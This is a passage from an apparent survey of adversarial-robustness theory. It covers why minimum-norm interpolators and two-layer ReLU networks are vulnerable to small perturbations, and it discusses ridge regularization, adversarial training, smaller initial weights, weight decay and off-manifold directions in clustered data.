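| Always answer 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under attack, the interpolator does worse than a predictor that ignores its input.

Hao and Zhang's theorem covers far more general eigenvalues. Order them from largest to smallest, and let $T_k = \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$ be the total variance beyond the first $k$ components. Two effective ranks measure how evenly that variance is spread:

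$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

If all the tail variances are equal, both count the tail directions. The tail starts at the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant multiple of $n$; call it $k^*$. As $n$ grows, with the covariance allowed to change along the way, the theorem requires:

- $k^*/n \to 0$, so that there are few high-variance directions compared with training inputs.
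- $n/R_{k^*} \to 0$, so that the tail has room for the noise of every label.
- The tail carries a vanishing share of the true signal, and fitting through the tail distorts the weights on the other directions by a vanishing amount.
- $n\sigma^2/T_{k^*} \to \infty$, so that the noise is large compared with the tail variance available per training input.

Under these conditions, the ordinary error of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero, but its adversarial risk goes to infinity for any fixed attack size. The expected squared length of the weights is at least a constant times $n\sigma^2/T_{k^*}$, the same expression as in the example.

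The weights can grow with the amount of data even when the label noise shrinks. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, the eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = i^{-(1+1/\sqrt n)}$ and the noise variance is $n^{-1/4}$. Up to constant factors, the noise contributes $n^{-3/4}$ to the ordinary error, but the squared length of the weights grows at least as fast as $n^{1/4}$. Going from ten thousand training inputs to a hundred million cuts the noise part of the ordinary error by a factor of 1,000 and raises the lower bound on the squared length by a factor of 10.

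Weak ridge regularization does not help. The tail already acts on the high-variance directions like weight decay with coefficient $T_{k^*}/n$, and the same bound on the weights holds, up to a constant, for any ridge coefficient $\mu$ below that value. In the 10,000-direction example, $T_{k^*}/n$ is 0.01, and the ridge predictor in the table needed a coefficient ten times as large.

That predictor kept its accuracy because the variances drop abruptly from 1 to 0.0001, which leaves a wide range of penalties that suppress the tail without suppressing the signal. Hao and Zhang proved that when the eigenvalues and true weights decay slowly, for any penalty, either the adversarial risk goes to infinity or the ratio of the ordinary error to the interpolator's goes to infinity. Since the interpolator's error goes to zero, a robust ridge predictor may still become accurate, but more slowly. Hao and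 Zhang note that when the eigenvalues or the true weights decay quickly, keeping only the leading directions gives both accuracy and robustness.

The result extends to two-layer ReLU networks under lazy training, which is nearly a linear problem. The extension requires a very wide network and an input dimension that grows faster than the number of training inputs. It therefore provides little evidence about networks whose hidden neurons change substantially during training.

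Peng and Yang's simulations show how much fitting noise can increase error under attack, even with only one input dimension. They estimated the curve $x^3 - x$ from 80 noisy points. A method that passes through every point while staying smooth elsewhere had a median squared error of 0.093, close to the 0.072 of an ordinary smoother. When an attacker could shift each test input by up to 0.05, the first method's error rose to 0.827 and the smoother's to 0.158. Peng and Yang also proved that a predictor can avoid the extra error from fitting noise by leaving gaps of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ between its outputs and the noisy labels.

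### Labels without noise

If the labels contain no noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of the true weights $w^*$ onto the span of the training inputs. A projection is never longer than the original, so $\|\hat w\|_2 \le \|w^*\|_2$. Hao and Zhang remark that the estimator is always robust in this case, and conclude that overfitting the noise causes the vulnerability. They also cite *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, by Chen, Cao and Gu, as evidence that classifiers trained to resist attacks can overfit benignly when the noise is low.

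"Robust" here means that the adversarial risk stays bounded, which is a weak guarantee. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies inputs with equal variance in every direction and labels that are an exact linear function of the inputs. The attacker may move an input only perpendicular to $w^*$, so the true label never changes. Even in this setting, adding a ridge penalty lowers the adversarial risk, and the best penalty grows with the ratio of dimensions to training inputs.

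Suppose there are eight times as many dimensions as training inputs, and $w^*$ has length 1. Projecting $w^*$ onto the span of the inputs leaves a weight of only about 0.125 along $w^*$. Because the span is tilted relative to $w^*$, the projection also has a perpendicular component of length about 0.33. The predictor therefore responds more strongly to an irrelevant direction than to the relevant one. For attacks of length 0.4, Donhauser and colleagues' formula gives this predictor a risk of 1.09, which is worse than the risk of 1 from always predicting 0, even though its error without attacks is only 0.875. Increasing the penalty shrinks the perpendicular component faster than it shrinks the weight along $w^*$. Without attacks, the error from the perpendicular component and the error from the missing weight along $w^*$ count equally, and the best penalty is zero.

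That last point agrees with *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler et al., 2025), which finds that increasing regularization never improves ordinary classification error in the noiseless case. A penalty that doesn't improve ordinary accuracy may thus still improve robustness. Donhauser and colleagues saw a similar effect in shallow networks that tell 1s from 3s in a cleaned version of MNIST, where stopping training early gave better accuracy under attack than training to convergence.

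### The interpolator as a solution of adversarial training

Hao and Zhang's result seems to conflict with a theorem in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* by Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022). They proved that adversarial training with sufficiently small perturbations produces exactly the minimum-norm interpolator. The predictor that Hao and Zhang call arbitrarily vulnerable is thus the best possible response to such perturbations of the training data.

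The simplest case has one training input, $x = 1$, with label $y = 1$. For a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the adversarial training loss is

$$(|1 - w| + \epsilon w)^2 = \big(1 - (1-\epsilon)w\big)^2$$

When $\epsilon < 1$, raising $w$ lowers this loss, so the best weight is exactly 1 and the predictor fits the label perfectly. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1, the best weight jumps to 0. Ridge regression instead gives $w = 1/(1+\mu)$, which equals 1 only when $\mu = 0$.

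The difference comes from the cross term in the square, $2\epsilon|r|\|w\|$, where $r$ is the residual. This term is linear in $|r|$, so even a tiny residual raises the loss in proportion to $\epsilon$, while the shorter weights it permits lower the loss only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. For small $\epsilon$, the loss is therefore lowest with zero residual. In the ridge loss, the residual appears only as $r^2$, which is negligible for tiny residuals, so the ridge solution always has a nonzero residual.

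In the 2023 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the exact threshold. For Euclidean attacks it can be written in terms of the coefficients $a_i$ that express the interpolator as a sum of training inputs, $\hat w = \sum_i a_i x_i$:

$$\bar\epsilon = \frac{\|\hat w\|_2}{n \max_i |a_i|}$$

The interpolator minimizes the adversarial training loss if and only if $\epsilon \le \bar\epsilon$.

The threshold explains why the two theorems are compatible. With zero residuals, the interpolator's adversarial training loss is $\epsilon^2\|\hat w\|_2^2$. A predictor that always answers 0 has a loss equal to the mean squared label, whatever the attack. The interpolator cannot be optimal once its loss is the larger of the two, so

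$$\bar\epsilon \le \frac{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^2}}{\|\hat w\|_2}$$

In Hao and Zhang's setting, the length of $\hat w$ goes to infinity. If the labels stay at a fixed scale, the threshold must go to zero, so any attack of fixed size eventually exceeds it. In the example with 10,000 tail directions, the bound on the threshold is about 0.14 and the threshold itself is about 0.04, so the attacks of length 0.1 in the table were too large for the equivalence to apply. Adversarial training with perturbations below 0.04 would have returned the same fragile predictor as training without them.

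The equivalence also concerns the training loss, which is computed as if noisy labels were correct. However, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the loss of robustness on new data. For attacks of length $\epsilon$, the square root of the adversarial risk exceeds the square root of the ordinary error by at most $\epsilon\|\hat w\|_2$. Noise lengthens $\hat w$, which makes this bound large.

Adding input features can raise or lower the threshold. When the fitted labels are mostly noise, $\bar\epsilon$ is roughly $\sqrt{T/n}$, divided by a factor that grows slowly with $n$. In an experiment with 60 training inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold rose as they added features, which is consistent with each new feature adding to the total variance $T$. The effect of adding features also depends on the norm. The equivalence pairs Euclidean attacks with the interpolator of smallest Euclidean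 norm, and sup-norm attacks with the interpolator of smallest $\|w\|_1$. For sup-norm attacks on the Euclidean interpolator, the bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features, and adding features can make the predictor less robust.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, extended the equivalence to attackers who can perturb some training inputs more than others, within an overall limit. Training again produces the minimum-norm interpolator if this limit is small enough, and weights of zero if it is large enough.

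Between these extremes, adversarial training shrinks the weights much as ridge regression does, and it can be easier to tune. Stefansson and colleagues show that a budget chosen without knowing the noise level still gives good error bounds for every attacker they study. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) compares the two methods for nonlinear kernel predictors. Ridge regression needs the signal-to-noise ratio to set its penalty well, while adversarial training adapts to the noise automatically. However, these guarantees concern ordinary error, and a budget that is ideal for accuracy may be too small to protect against a given attack.

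### When the data itself calls for large weights

For a fixed set of directions, the noise in the weights shrinks as the training set grows. Large weights along small-eigenvalue directions can also be correct, in which case more data does not remove them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, analyse such a case, where two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$ have normally distributed inputs with means $m$ and $-m$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier is the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}m$. Along a principal component of $\Sigma$ with variance $\lambda_j$, its weight is $m_j/\lambda_j$, so a small difference between the means gets a large weight if the variance is small enough.

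This classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations of the data, a measure known as the Mahalanobis distance. A step of 0.1 counts as 0.1 along a direction with standard deviation 1, but as 10 along a direction with standard deviation 0.01. The attacker's limit, the Euclidean norm, counts both steps equally. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to this mismatch. Their theorem considers an attacker who pays a price, with coefficient $c$, for the size of the perturbation, and measures the damage by the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows as an input becomes less probable under the model. In terms of the eigenvalues, the attack raises the expected loss by

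$$\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left[\left(\frac{c\lambda_j}{c\lambda_j - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

The formula requires $c\lambda_j > 1$ for every $j$, and each term grows rapidly as $\lambda_j$ falls towards $1/c$. With $c = 2$ and two directions of variance 1, the total is 6. Changing the variances to 1.4 and 0.6 keeps their sum the same but raises the total to 36.4, of which 35 comes from the second direction. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the two measures of distance are then proportional.

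The class means do not appear in this formula. A low-variance direction along which the means coincide therefore adds to the loss, even though the classifier gives it zero weight, so perturbing the input along it never changes the predicted class. The theorem is about how improbable an attacker can make an input look, which is only indirectly related to the distance to the decision boundary. Among the low-variance directions, only those that carry information about the label affect the decision in this model.

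Ilyas and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training does to the model. It learns the true means, but replaces each variance $\lambda_j$ with

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{2} + \kappa + \sqrt{\kappa\lambda_j + \frac{\lambda_j^2}{4}}$$

where $\kappa$ is zero without an attack and grows with its strength. With $\kappa = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weight along the first direction falls by 16%, and the weight along the second by 93%. As in ridge regression, the small eigenvalues change most, and if the second direction carried much of the information about the label, the classifier loses accuracy on unaltered inputs.

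## Two-layer ReLU networks trained on a linear subspace

Each hidden neuron in a two-layer network has its own weight vector. If the data leaves some input directions unused, each vector keeps a random, untrained component in those directions. Melamed and colleagues proved that these components do not cancel out across neurons, so the output changes steeply as the input moves off the data subspace. In a sufficiently narrow network, moving along a single direction can flip the predicted class of any input in the subspace.

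### Trained and untrained weights

The theorems concern a network with $d$ input entries and $m$ hidden neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Neuron $i$ is active for an input $x$ if $w_i \cdot x$ is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Each output weight $u_i$ is fixed at random to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. The entries of each $w_i$ start as random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/d$, a standard choice. Gradient descent or SGD then trains the $w_i$ on the logistic loss $L(q) = \log(1 + e^{-q})$, where $q$ is the output margin. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace $P$ of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ unused dimensions. The theorems make no other assumption about the data.

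For a training input $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is

$$L'(q)\; y\; u_i\; \sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\; x$$

Everything in front of the final $x$ is a scalar, so the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its initial value, as in a linear predictor.

The untrained parts also don't affect training, because they contribute nothing to the output on any input in $P$. Two networks that start with the same weights inside $P$ and different weights outside it compute the same function on $P$ at every training step. After training, the $\hat w_i$ are therefore still random vectors, independent of each other and of what the network has learned, so Melamed and colleagues can analyse a trained network with the mathematics used for random networks.

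### The gradient off the subspace

Take an input $x_0$ in $P$ for which $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active. The part of the input gradient perpendicular to $P$ is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the active neurons. Each entry of this sum has variance $k/(md)$, and there are $\ell$ entries, so its squared length is about $k\ell/(md)$. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the squared length is at least half that:

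$$\big\|\nabla_{\!\perp} N(x_0)\big\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

The terms do not cancel, because a sum of $k$ independent random vectors is about $\sqrt k$ times as long as one of them. The network's width matters only through the fraction of active neurons.

Suppose half the neurons are active and the data spans 28 dimensions of an input space the size of an MNIST image, so $d = 784$ and $\ell = 756$. The bound is then 0.49, with a failure probability of about $3 \times 10^{-21}$, and the typical value is 0.69. If the only unused directions are the 65 always-black pixels of MNIST, the bound falls to 0.14.

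If the gradient stayed constant, an input with output 3 would be about 4.3 units from the decision boundary for a gradient of typical size, and at most 6.1 units for a gradient at the lower bound. These distances are fairly small compared with the length of the input, which is about 28 for 784 entries of size about 1.

The estimate depends on how large the outputs become during training. The slope of the logistic loss has size $e^{-q}/(1 + e^{-q})$, which shrinks exponentially as the output margin $q$ grows. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of $q$, which does not affect the conclusion.) Melamed and colleagues infer that training effectively stops once the smallest output margin reaches about $\log^2 d$, because the slope there is smaller than any power of $1/d$. For very large $d$, $\log^2 d$ is tiny compared with the input length $\sqrt d$, so the boundary must be relatively close.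 At $d = 784$, however, $\log^2 d$ is about 44, and an output that large would put the boundary about 64 units away, more than twice the length of the input. For inputs of this dimension, the boundary is therefore close only if training stops at much smaller outputs.

### One direction for all inputs

The decision boundary can be far away even where the gradient is steep, because neurons can switch on or off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues address this in their second theorem by moving the input along a direction other than the gradient.

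In a simple example, a network has four neurons, and its data varies along one coordinate while four other coordinates are always zero. Each neuron has an untrained weight of 0.5 on a different one of those four.

| Neuron | Output weight | Weight on the data coordinate | Unused coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 2 | 1st |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2nd |
| C | +1 | −1 | 3rd |
| D | −1 | −2 | 4th |

An input at 1 on the data coordinate activates A and B, and the output is $2 - 1 = 1$. An input at −1 activates C and D, and the output is $1 - 2 = -1$.

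Let $v$ be the unit vector that raises the unused coordinates of A and C by 0.5 and lowers those of B and D by 0.5. Moving the first input a distance $t$ against $v$ lowers A by $0.25t$ and raises B by $0.25t$, so the output becomes $1 - 0.5t$ and reaches zero at $t = 2$. Moving the second input along $v$ raises C and lowers D, and the output again reaches zero at $t = 2$.

The gradient involves only the active neurons, so it differs between the two inputs. For each direction, the table gives the distance to the boundary, using whichever sign moves the output towards zero.

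| Direction off the subspace | Input at 1 | Input at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| $v$, built from all four neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient at the input at 1 (A and B) | 1.41 | 8.49 |
| Gradient at the input at −1 (C and D) | 8.49 | 1.41 |

Moving along the gradient is the faster way to change the network's output for the input where the gradient was computed, but it doesn't change the output for the other input until a neuron activates there, at a distance of 5.66.

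The general construction is the same. The direction adds up the untrained parts of all the neurons, each with the sign of its output weight:

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\, \hat w_i$$

How a move along $v$ affects neuron $i$ depends on the dot product

$$\hat w_i \cdot v = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\|\hat w_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} \mathrm{sign}(u_j)\; \hat w_i \cdot \hat w_j$$

The first term has size about $\ell/d$. The remaining terms have random signs and add up to about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. If there are many more unused dimensions than neurons, the first term is larger than the sum of the others for every neuron. Moving against $v$ then lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input to every neuron with a negative one. No neuron's contribution to the output increases, whether or not the neuron was active at the start. The proof does not move along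 the gradient because an inactive neuron could then switch on and oppose the change.

The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. For an input $x_0$ in $P$, let $k'$ be the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to $N(x_0)$. Then, with probability at least $1 - 5(m e^{-\ell/16} + d^{-1/2})$, a perturbation along $v$ or $-v$ changes the predicted class, and its length is at most

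$$8\sqrt 2\;\, |N(x_0)|\; \frac{m}{k'}\, \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

Only the length and sign of the perturbation depend on the input. The proof counts only the $k'$ neurons that are certain to contribute to the change in output from the start. The perturbation is also large enough to take the output from $N(x_0)$ to $-N(x_0)$ or beyond, so the decision boundary is closer to $x_0$ than the bound suggests.

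The constants are loose. With $d = 784$, $\ell = 756$ and a quarter of the neurons counted in $k'$, the guaranteed perturbation length is 46 times the output, so an input with an output of 1 might need a perturbation longer than itself. If the untrained parts were exactly perpendicular and half the neurons stayed active, a length of about 2 would be enough. The theorem shows that one direction works for all inputs and that the perturbation's length is proportional to the output, but not that this length is small for an image.

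### How wide the network can be

The condition on $\ell$ allows only narrow networks. With $d = 784$ and $\ell = 756$ unused dimensions, the theorem covers three neurons, which need 567 unused dimensions, but not four, which need 906. Even for three neurons, it guarantees success only with probability 0.82, because the term $5/\sqrt d$ is already 0.18. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 entries), the limit is about 200 neurons even if the data uses hardly any of the dimensions. The theorem therefore illustrates a mechanism but doesn't cover networks of practical width for image-sized inputs.

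Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and simple estimates support this. With 100 neurons and 756 unused dimensions, the first term in $\hat w_i \cdot v$ is about 0.96 and the random terms are typically about 0.35. Nearly every neuron therefore already moves in the intended direction. The constant is large because the proof requires all neurons to do so at once, with high probability.

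In a much wider network, the random terms dominate and the argument about $v$ no longer holds for individual neurons, but the gradient predicts changes in the output more reliably. At the start of training, a typical neuron's input has size about 1 when the network's input has length 28. Moving the network's input a distance of 3 in the unused directions changes the neuron's input by only about $3/28 \approx 0.1$, so few neurons switch on or off. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that wide two-layer networks with entirely random weights have small adversarial perturbations.

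### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

If the starting weights have standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the gradient off the subspace, again with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$:

$$\big\|\nabla_{\!\perp} N(x_0)\big\| \;\le\; \beta \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

At the standard scale, this is exactly twice the lower bound. In the running example, the gradient therefore lies between 0.49 and 0.98.

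Melamed and colleagues suggest $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt 2)$, which guarantees a gradient of at most $1/\sqrt d$. At $d = 784$, this divides the standard starting weights by about 40. If the gradient stayed that small along the way, flipping the sign of an output of 1 would require a perturbation roughly as long as the input itself.

A cruder bound holds whichever neurons switch. Since the squares of the output weights sum to 1, an off-manifold perturbation $z$ changes the output by at most the length of $z$ times the largest singular value of the matrix with rows $\hat w_i$. For random weights, this value is about $\beta(\sqrt m + \sqrt \ell)$. With 100 neurons, it is 1.34 at the standard scale and 0.034 at the reduced one. An input with output 1 must therefore move at least 0.75 units off the subspace to reach the boundary at the standard scale, and at least 30 units at the reduced scale.

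The other remedy is weight decay. The penalty shrinks the untrained parts by a constant factor at every step, as in the linear case. With step size $\eta$ and coefficient $\mu$, the upper bound after $T$ steps is

$$(1 - \eta\mu)^T \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}$$

To match the reduced starting scale at $d = 784$, the factor in front has to fall to about 1/40. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.0005$, this takes about 74,000 steps, or 157 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 128, whereas starting at the reduced scale gives the same protection from the first step.

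### Experiments

Melamed and colleagues first tested these predictions on problems small enough to plot. They placed seven points along a line in the plane and trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons to separate their labels. Unlike in the theorems, both layers were trainable and had biases. The boundary separated the points correctly but then ran close to the line, so a small move off the line changed the predicted class. Dividing the initial weights by three, or adding weight decay, moved the boundary there much farther from the line. With one unused dimension and 100 neurons, the experiment is far from meeting the theorem's condition on width.

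They repeated the test with a network of 400 neurons and 25 points arranged in a grid on a plane in three-dimensional space. Either remedy made the boundary almost perpendicular to the plane, so moving a point straight off the plane hardly brings it closer to the boundary.

Training of the toy networks stopped very early, when the smallest output margin reached 0.3 for the seven points and 0.1 for the 25 points. At a margin of 0.3, the logistic loss is 0.55, not far below the 0.69 of a network that always outputs zero. The distance off the subspace is roughly proportional to the output, so stopping early makes the effect look larger than it would after ordinary training.

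In two larger experiments, Melamed and colleagues measured distances to the decision boundary in 784 dimensions. One used random points on a sphere in a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other used MNIST images reduced to their top 32 principal components. They trained three-layer networks, dividing only the first layer's initial weights by various factors, and then attacked 200 random points in each dataset within the data subspace, perpendicular to it, and without restriction. Smaller initial weights increased the distance for perpendicular and unrestricted attacks but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

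This fits the theory, in which the untrained parts have no effect inside the subspace. It also limits how much the remedy can achieve. In a linear classifier, if the boundary is 3 units away within the subspace and 1 unit away orthogonal to it, an unrestricted attacker must move the input 0.95 units to reach the boundary. Increasing the second distance to 10 raises this to 2.87 units, and no further increase can raise it above 3.

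### Training to convergence

Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability disappears if training runs to convergence. They use a theorem proved by Lyu and Li (2019) in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, which applies to networks whose output scales as a power of their weights, such as ReLU networks without biases. Once such a network fits all its training data, further training on the logistic loss makes the weights grow without limit. The direction of the full weight vector approaches solutions of a margin-maximization problem, and in these solutions each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs.

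A sum of training inputs has no component perpendicular to the data subspace, so the untrained, perpendicular components must make up a vanishing share of the weights in the limit. This happens because the trained components keep growing while the untrained ones stay fixed. The network's output also grows, but its gradient perpendicular to the subspace stays about the same size, so the distance to the decision boundary in those directions grows to infinity.

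Haldar and colleagues concede that real training is finite and that the starting weights are then "still a factor to consider", but they deny that these weights are the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability. In their simulations, starting weights a hundred times smaller than usual improved robustness only slightly, and so did weight decay. But each cluster in their data was shifted off the common subspace by a small random amount, so training also changed the weights in directions off the subspace. The simulations therefore show that off-manifold vulnerability can have another cause, and do not contradict Melamed and colleagues' theorems.

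The practical importance of the objection depends on how fast the trained weights grow. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the weights of a linear classifier grow as $\log t$ after $t$ steps. They extended the result to ReLU networks in which only one layer is trainable, as in Melamed and colleagues' setting, provided that the loss goes to zero and neurons eventually stop switching on and off for the training inputs. Doubling the distance to the boundary in the unused directions then requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

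The growth is much faster at the beginning. Consider a single training point whose output margin $q$ rises at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, $1/(1 + e^q)$. Starting from zero, the time to reach $q$ is proportional to $q + e^q - 1$. With the typical gradient of 0.69 from the example above, this gives:

| Output margin | Loss | Training time, relative to the first row | Approximate distance off the subspace |
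|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 34 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 34,000 | 14 |
| 30 | $10^{-13}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ | 43 |

Raising the output margin from 0.3 to 3 takes little training and makes the network ten times more robust off the subspace. Ordinary gradient descent cannot, in practice, raise the margin by another factor of ten. Dividing the initial weights by ten also makes the network ten times more robust, without adding training time.

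Training of real networks usually stops in the middle of this table. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and recorded a training loss of 0.02 after 200 passes through the data and 0.00003 after 4,000. The norm of its last layer was 13.6 after 50 passes and 27.5 after 4,000, so 80 times as much training only about doubled it. Over that range, an untrained component of fixed size would have shrunk by about half relative to the norm.

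Traces of the starting weights can last a very long time even in a still simpler network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed two ReLU neurons with biases trained to separate the points −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. They showed that the position of the actual boundary is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights, while its denominator grows only as $\log t$. For almost every start that classifies both points correctly, the gap to the best boundary therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$. In about 10% of successful runs with a standard initialization, the constant is at least 1. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position then requires a denominator of about 100, which would take more than $10^{40}$ steps. This problem has no unused input direction,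 but here too, training makes the remaining effect of the starting weights relatively small without removing it.

Larger steps can speed up convergence. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a learning rate that rose as the loss fell, a schedule that is not part of ordinary training. This brought the loss below $10^{-800}$. After 10,000 passes through the data, the normalized margin (the smallest output margin divided by a power of the weight norm) was more than six times as large as with a constant learning rate. Robustness also improved noticeably on both training and test images.

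The objection therefore holds in the limit, but in practice training stops long before then. The untrained weights matter most when training starts from large weights, uses little weight decay and stops at a fairly high loss. Even a network trained to convergence would not be robust in every direction. Melamed and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that, for nearly perpendicular training points, the networks that training can converge to still have small adversarial perturbations. Since the weights of those networks are sums of training inputs, that vulnerability lies within the span of the data.

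### Deeper networks

In a deeper fully connected network, the first layer's weights still receive no gradient in the unused directions. But training changes the later layers, which can amplify or suppress the random signal that a perturbation in these directions produces. Melamed and colleagues' proof does not cover this case, but they repeated the seven-point experiment with a five-layer network, training every layer. The boundary again ran close to the line of data, and smaller starting weights or weight decay again moved it away.

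Depth also weakens the argument from convergence. Lyu and Li showed that the norm of the weights grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$ in a network with $L$ trained layers. If all layers grow at the same rate, the output grows as $\log t$. A perturbation in the unused directions passes through the fixed part of the first layer and then through $L - 1$ growing layers, so its effect grows as $(\log t)^{(L-1)/L}$. The distance to the boundary scales as the output divided by this effect, so it grows as $(\log t)^{1/L}$. Doubling the distance requires raising the number of steps to the 2nd power when $L = 1$, the 4th power when $L = 2$ and the 32nd power when $L = 5$.

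Among more recent theory on deep networks, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) study untrained networks with random weights. Ennadir and colleagues' bound covers trained deep networks, but it treats all input directions alike and so cannot isolate the effect of untrained components. None of the three works extends Melamed and colleagues' theorems to trained deep networks.

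Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, need a separate argument because a convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The weights applied to a black corner pixel are also applied to pixels at the centre, where the images vary, so they receive a gradient. A filter keeps an untrained component only if some pattern is missing from every patch of every training image. An image dataset can therefore have hundreds of unused input directions even when every filter weight is trained.

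## Clustered and curved data

When the training data fills a flat subspace, the weights perpendicular to it keep their starting values. Real images, however, form clusters, and the ways an image can realistically vary differ from one image to the next. Training on such data changes the weights in directions that lead away from the data and can make a network more sensitive to those directions.

### Offsets between clusters

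Haldar and colleagues model each cluster as a flat piece of low dimension, shifted by its own random offset. An input in cluster $r$ is

$$\tilde x = Mx + \zeta^{(r)} + \omega$$

The signal $x$ is a vector with $d$ entries, equal to the cluster's mean plus the input's deviation from it. The matrix $M$ has $d$ perpendicular unit columns and maps the signal into the $D$-dimensional input space. The offset $\zeta^{(r)}$ is the same for every input in the cluster, and its entries are random with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The term $\omega$ is small noise. The dimension gap is $g = D - d$. Haldar and colleagues call the $g$ directions perpendicular to the columns of $M$ off-manifold.

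They study a two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence. By Lyu and Li's theorem, the weight vector of each hidden neuron $j$ is then a weighted sum of training inputs, $w_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\tilde x_i$. Let $P$ be the projection onto the off-manifold directions. It removes the signal, because $PM = 0$, and leaves

$$P w_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, P\big(\zeta^{(r_i)} + \omega_i\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the cluster of input $i$. The rest of $w_j$ responds to the signal. For an unaltered input from cluster $r$, $Pw_j$ adds roughly $Pw_j \cdot \zeta^{(r)}$ to the neuron's input. This is the same number for the whole cluster, so $Pw_j$ acts as an extra bias. An attacker, however, can move the input along $Pw_j$ by any amount.

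The extra bias grows with the other trained weights, so unlike an untrained weight component, it does not become negligible at convergence. Training increases this bias because all inputs in a cluster share a label, so the cluster's offset helps predict that label. Even when the signal alone separates the classes, also using the offsets gives a larger output margin for the same total weight.

For example, the data might form two clusters, one per class, each narrow enough to treat as a point. The signal coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Each cluster also has an offset of length 1 in a random direction among $g$ further coordinates, so the two offsets are nearly perpendicular. The linear classifier that separates the points by the largest margin has weights proportional to their difference. When scaled to output +1 and −1 at the two points, it has a weight of 0.67 on the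 signal and a weight vector of length 0.47 on the other coordinates.

| Further coordinates | Euclidean distance along the signal | Euclidean distance off the manifold | Sup-norm distance off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.027 |

The Euclidean distances depend only on the length of the offsets, while the sup-norm distance shrinks as the number of coordinates grows.

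### The dimension-gap theorem

Haldar and colleagues proved similar rates for the ReLU network. If a new input fits their model of the data, the converged network classifies it correctly with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-D/16}$. But with high probability, some off-manifold perturbation changes its class, and so does some perturbation along the manifold. Up to constants, the smallest such perturbations are no larger than:

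| Direction | Euclidean norm | Sup norm |
|---|---|---|
| Off the manifold | $\dfrac{d}{c\,\tau\sqrt{kg}}$ | $\dfrac{d\sqrt{\log 2g}}{c\,\tau g}$ |
| Along the manifold | $\dfrac{1}{c}\sqrt{\dfrac{d}{k(2+\tau^2)}}$ | $\dfrac{\sqrt d + \tau\sqrt{\log 2d}}{c\,(2+\tau^2)}$ |

Here $k$ is the number of clusters and $c$ is the fraction of them that belong to the class with fewer clusters. The off-manifold perturbation points along the sum of the clusters' offsets, with each offset multiplied by its cluster's label and projected off the manifold. As in the flat-subspace theorem, the same direction works for every input.

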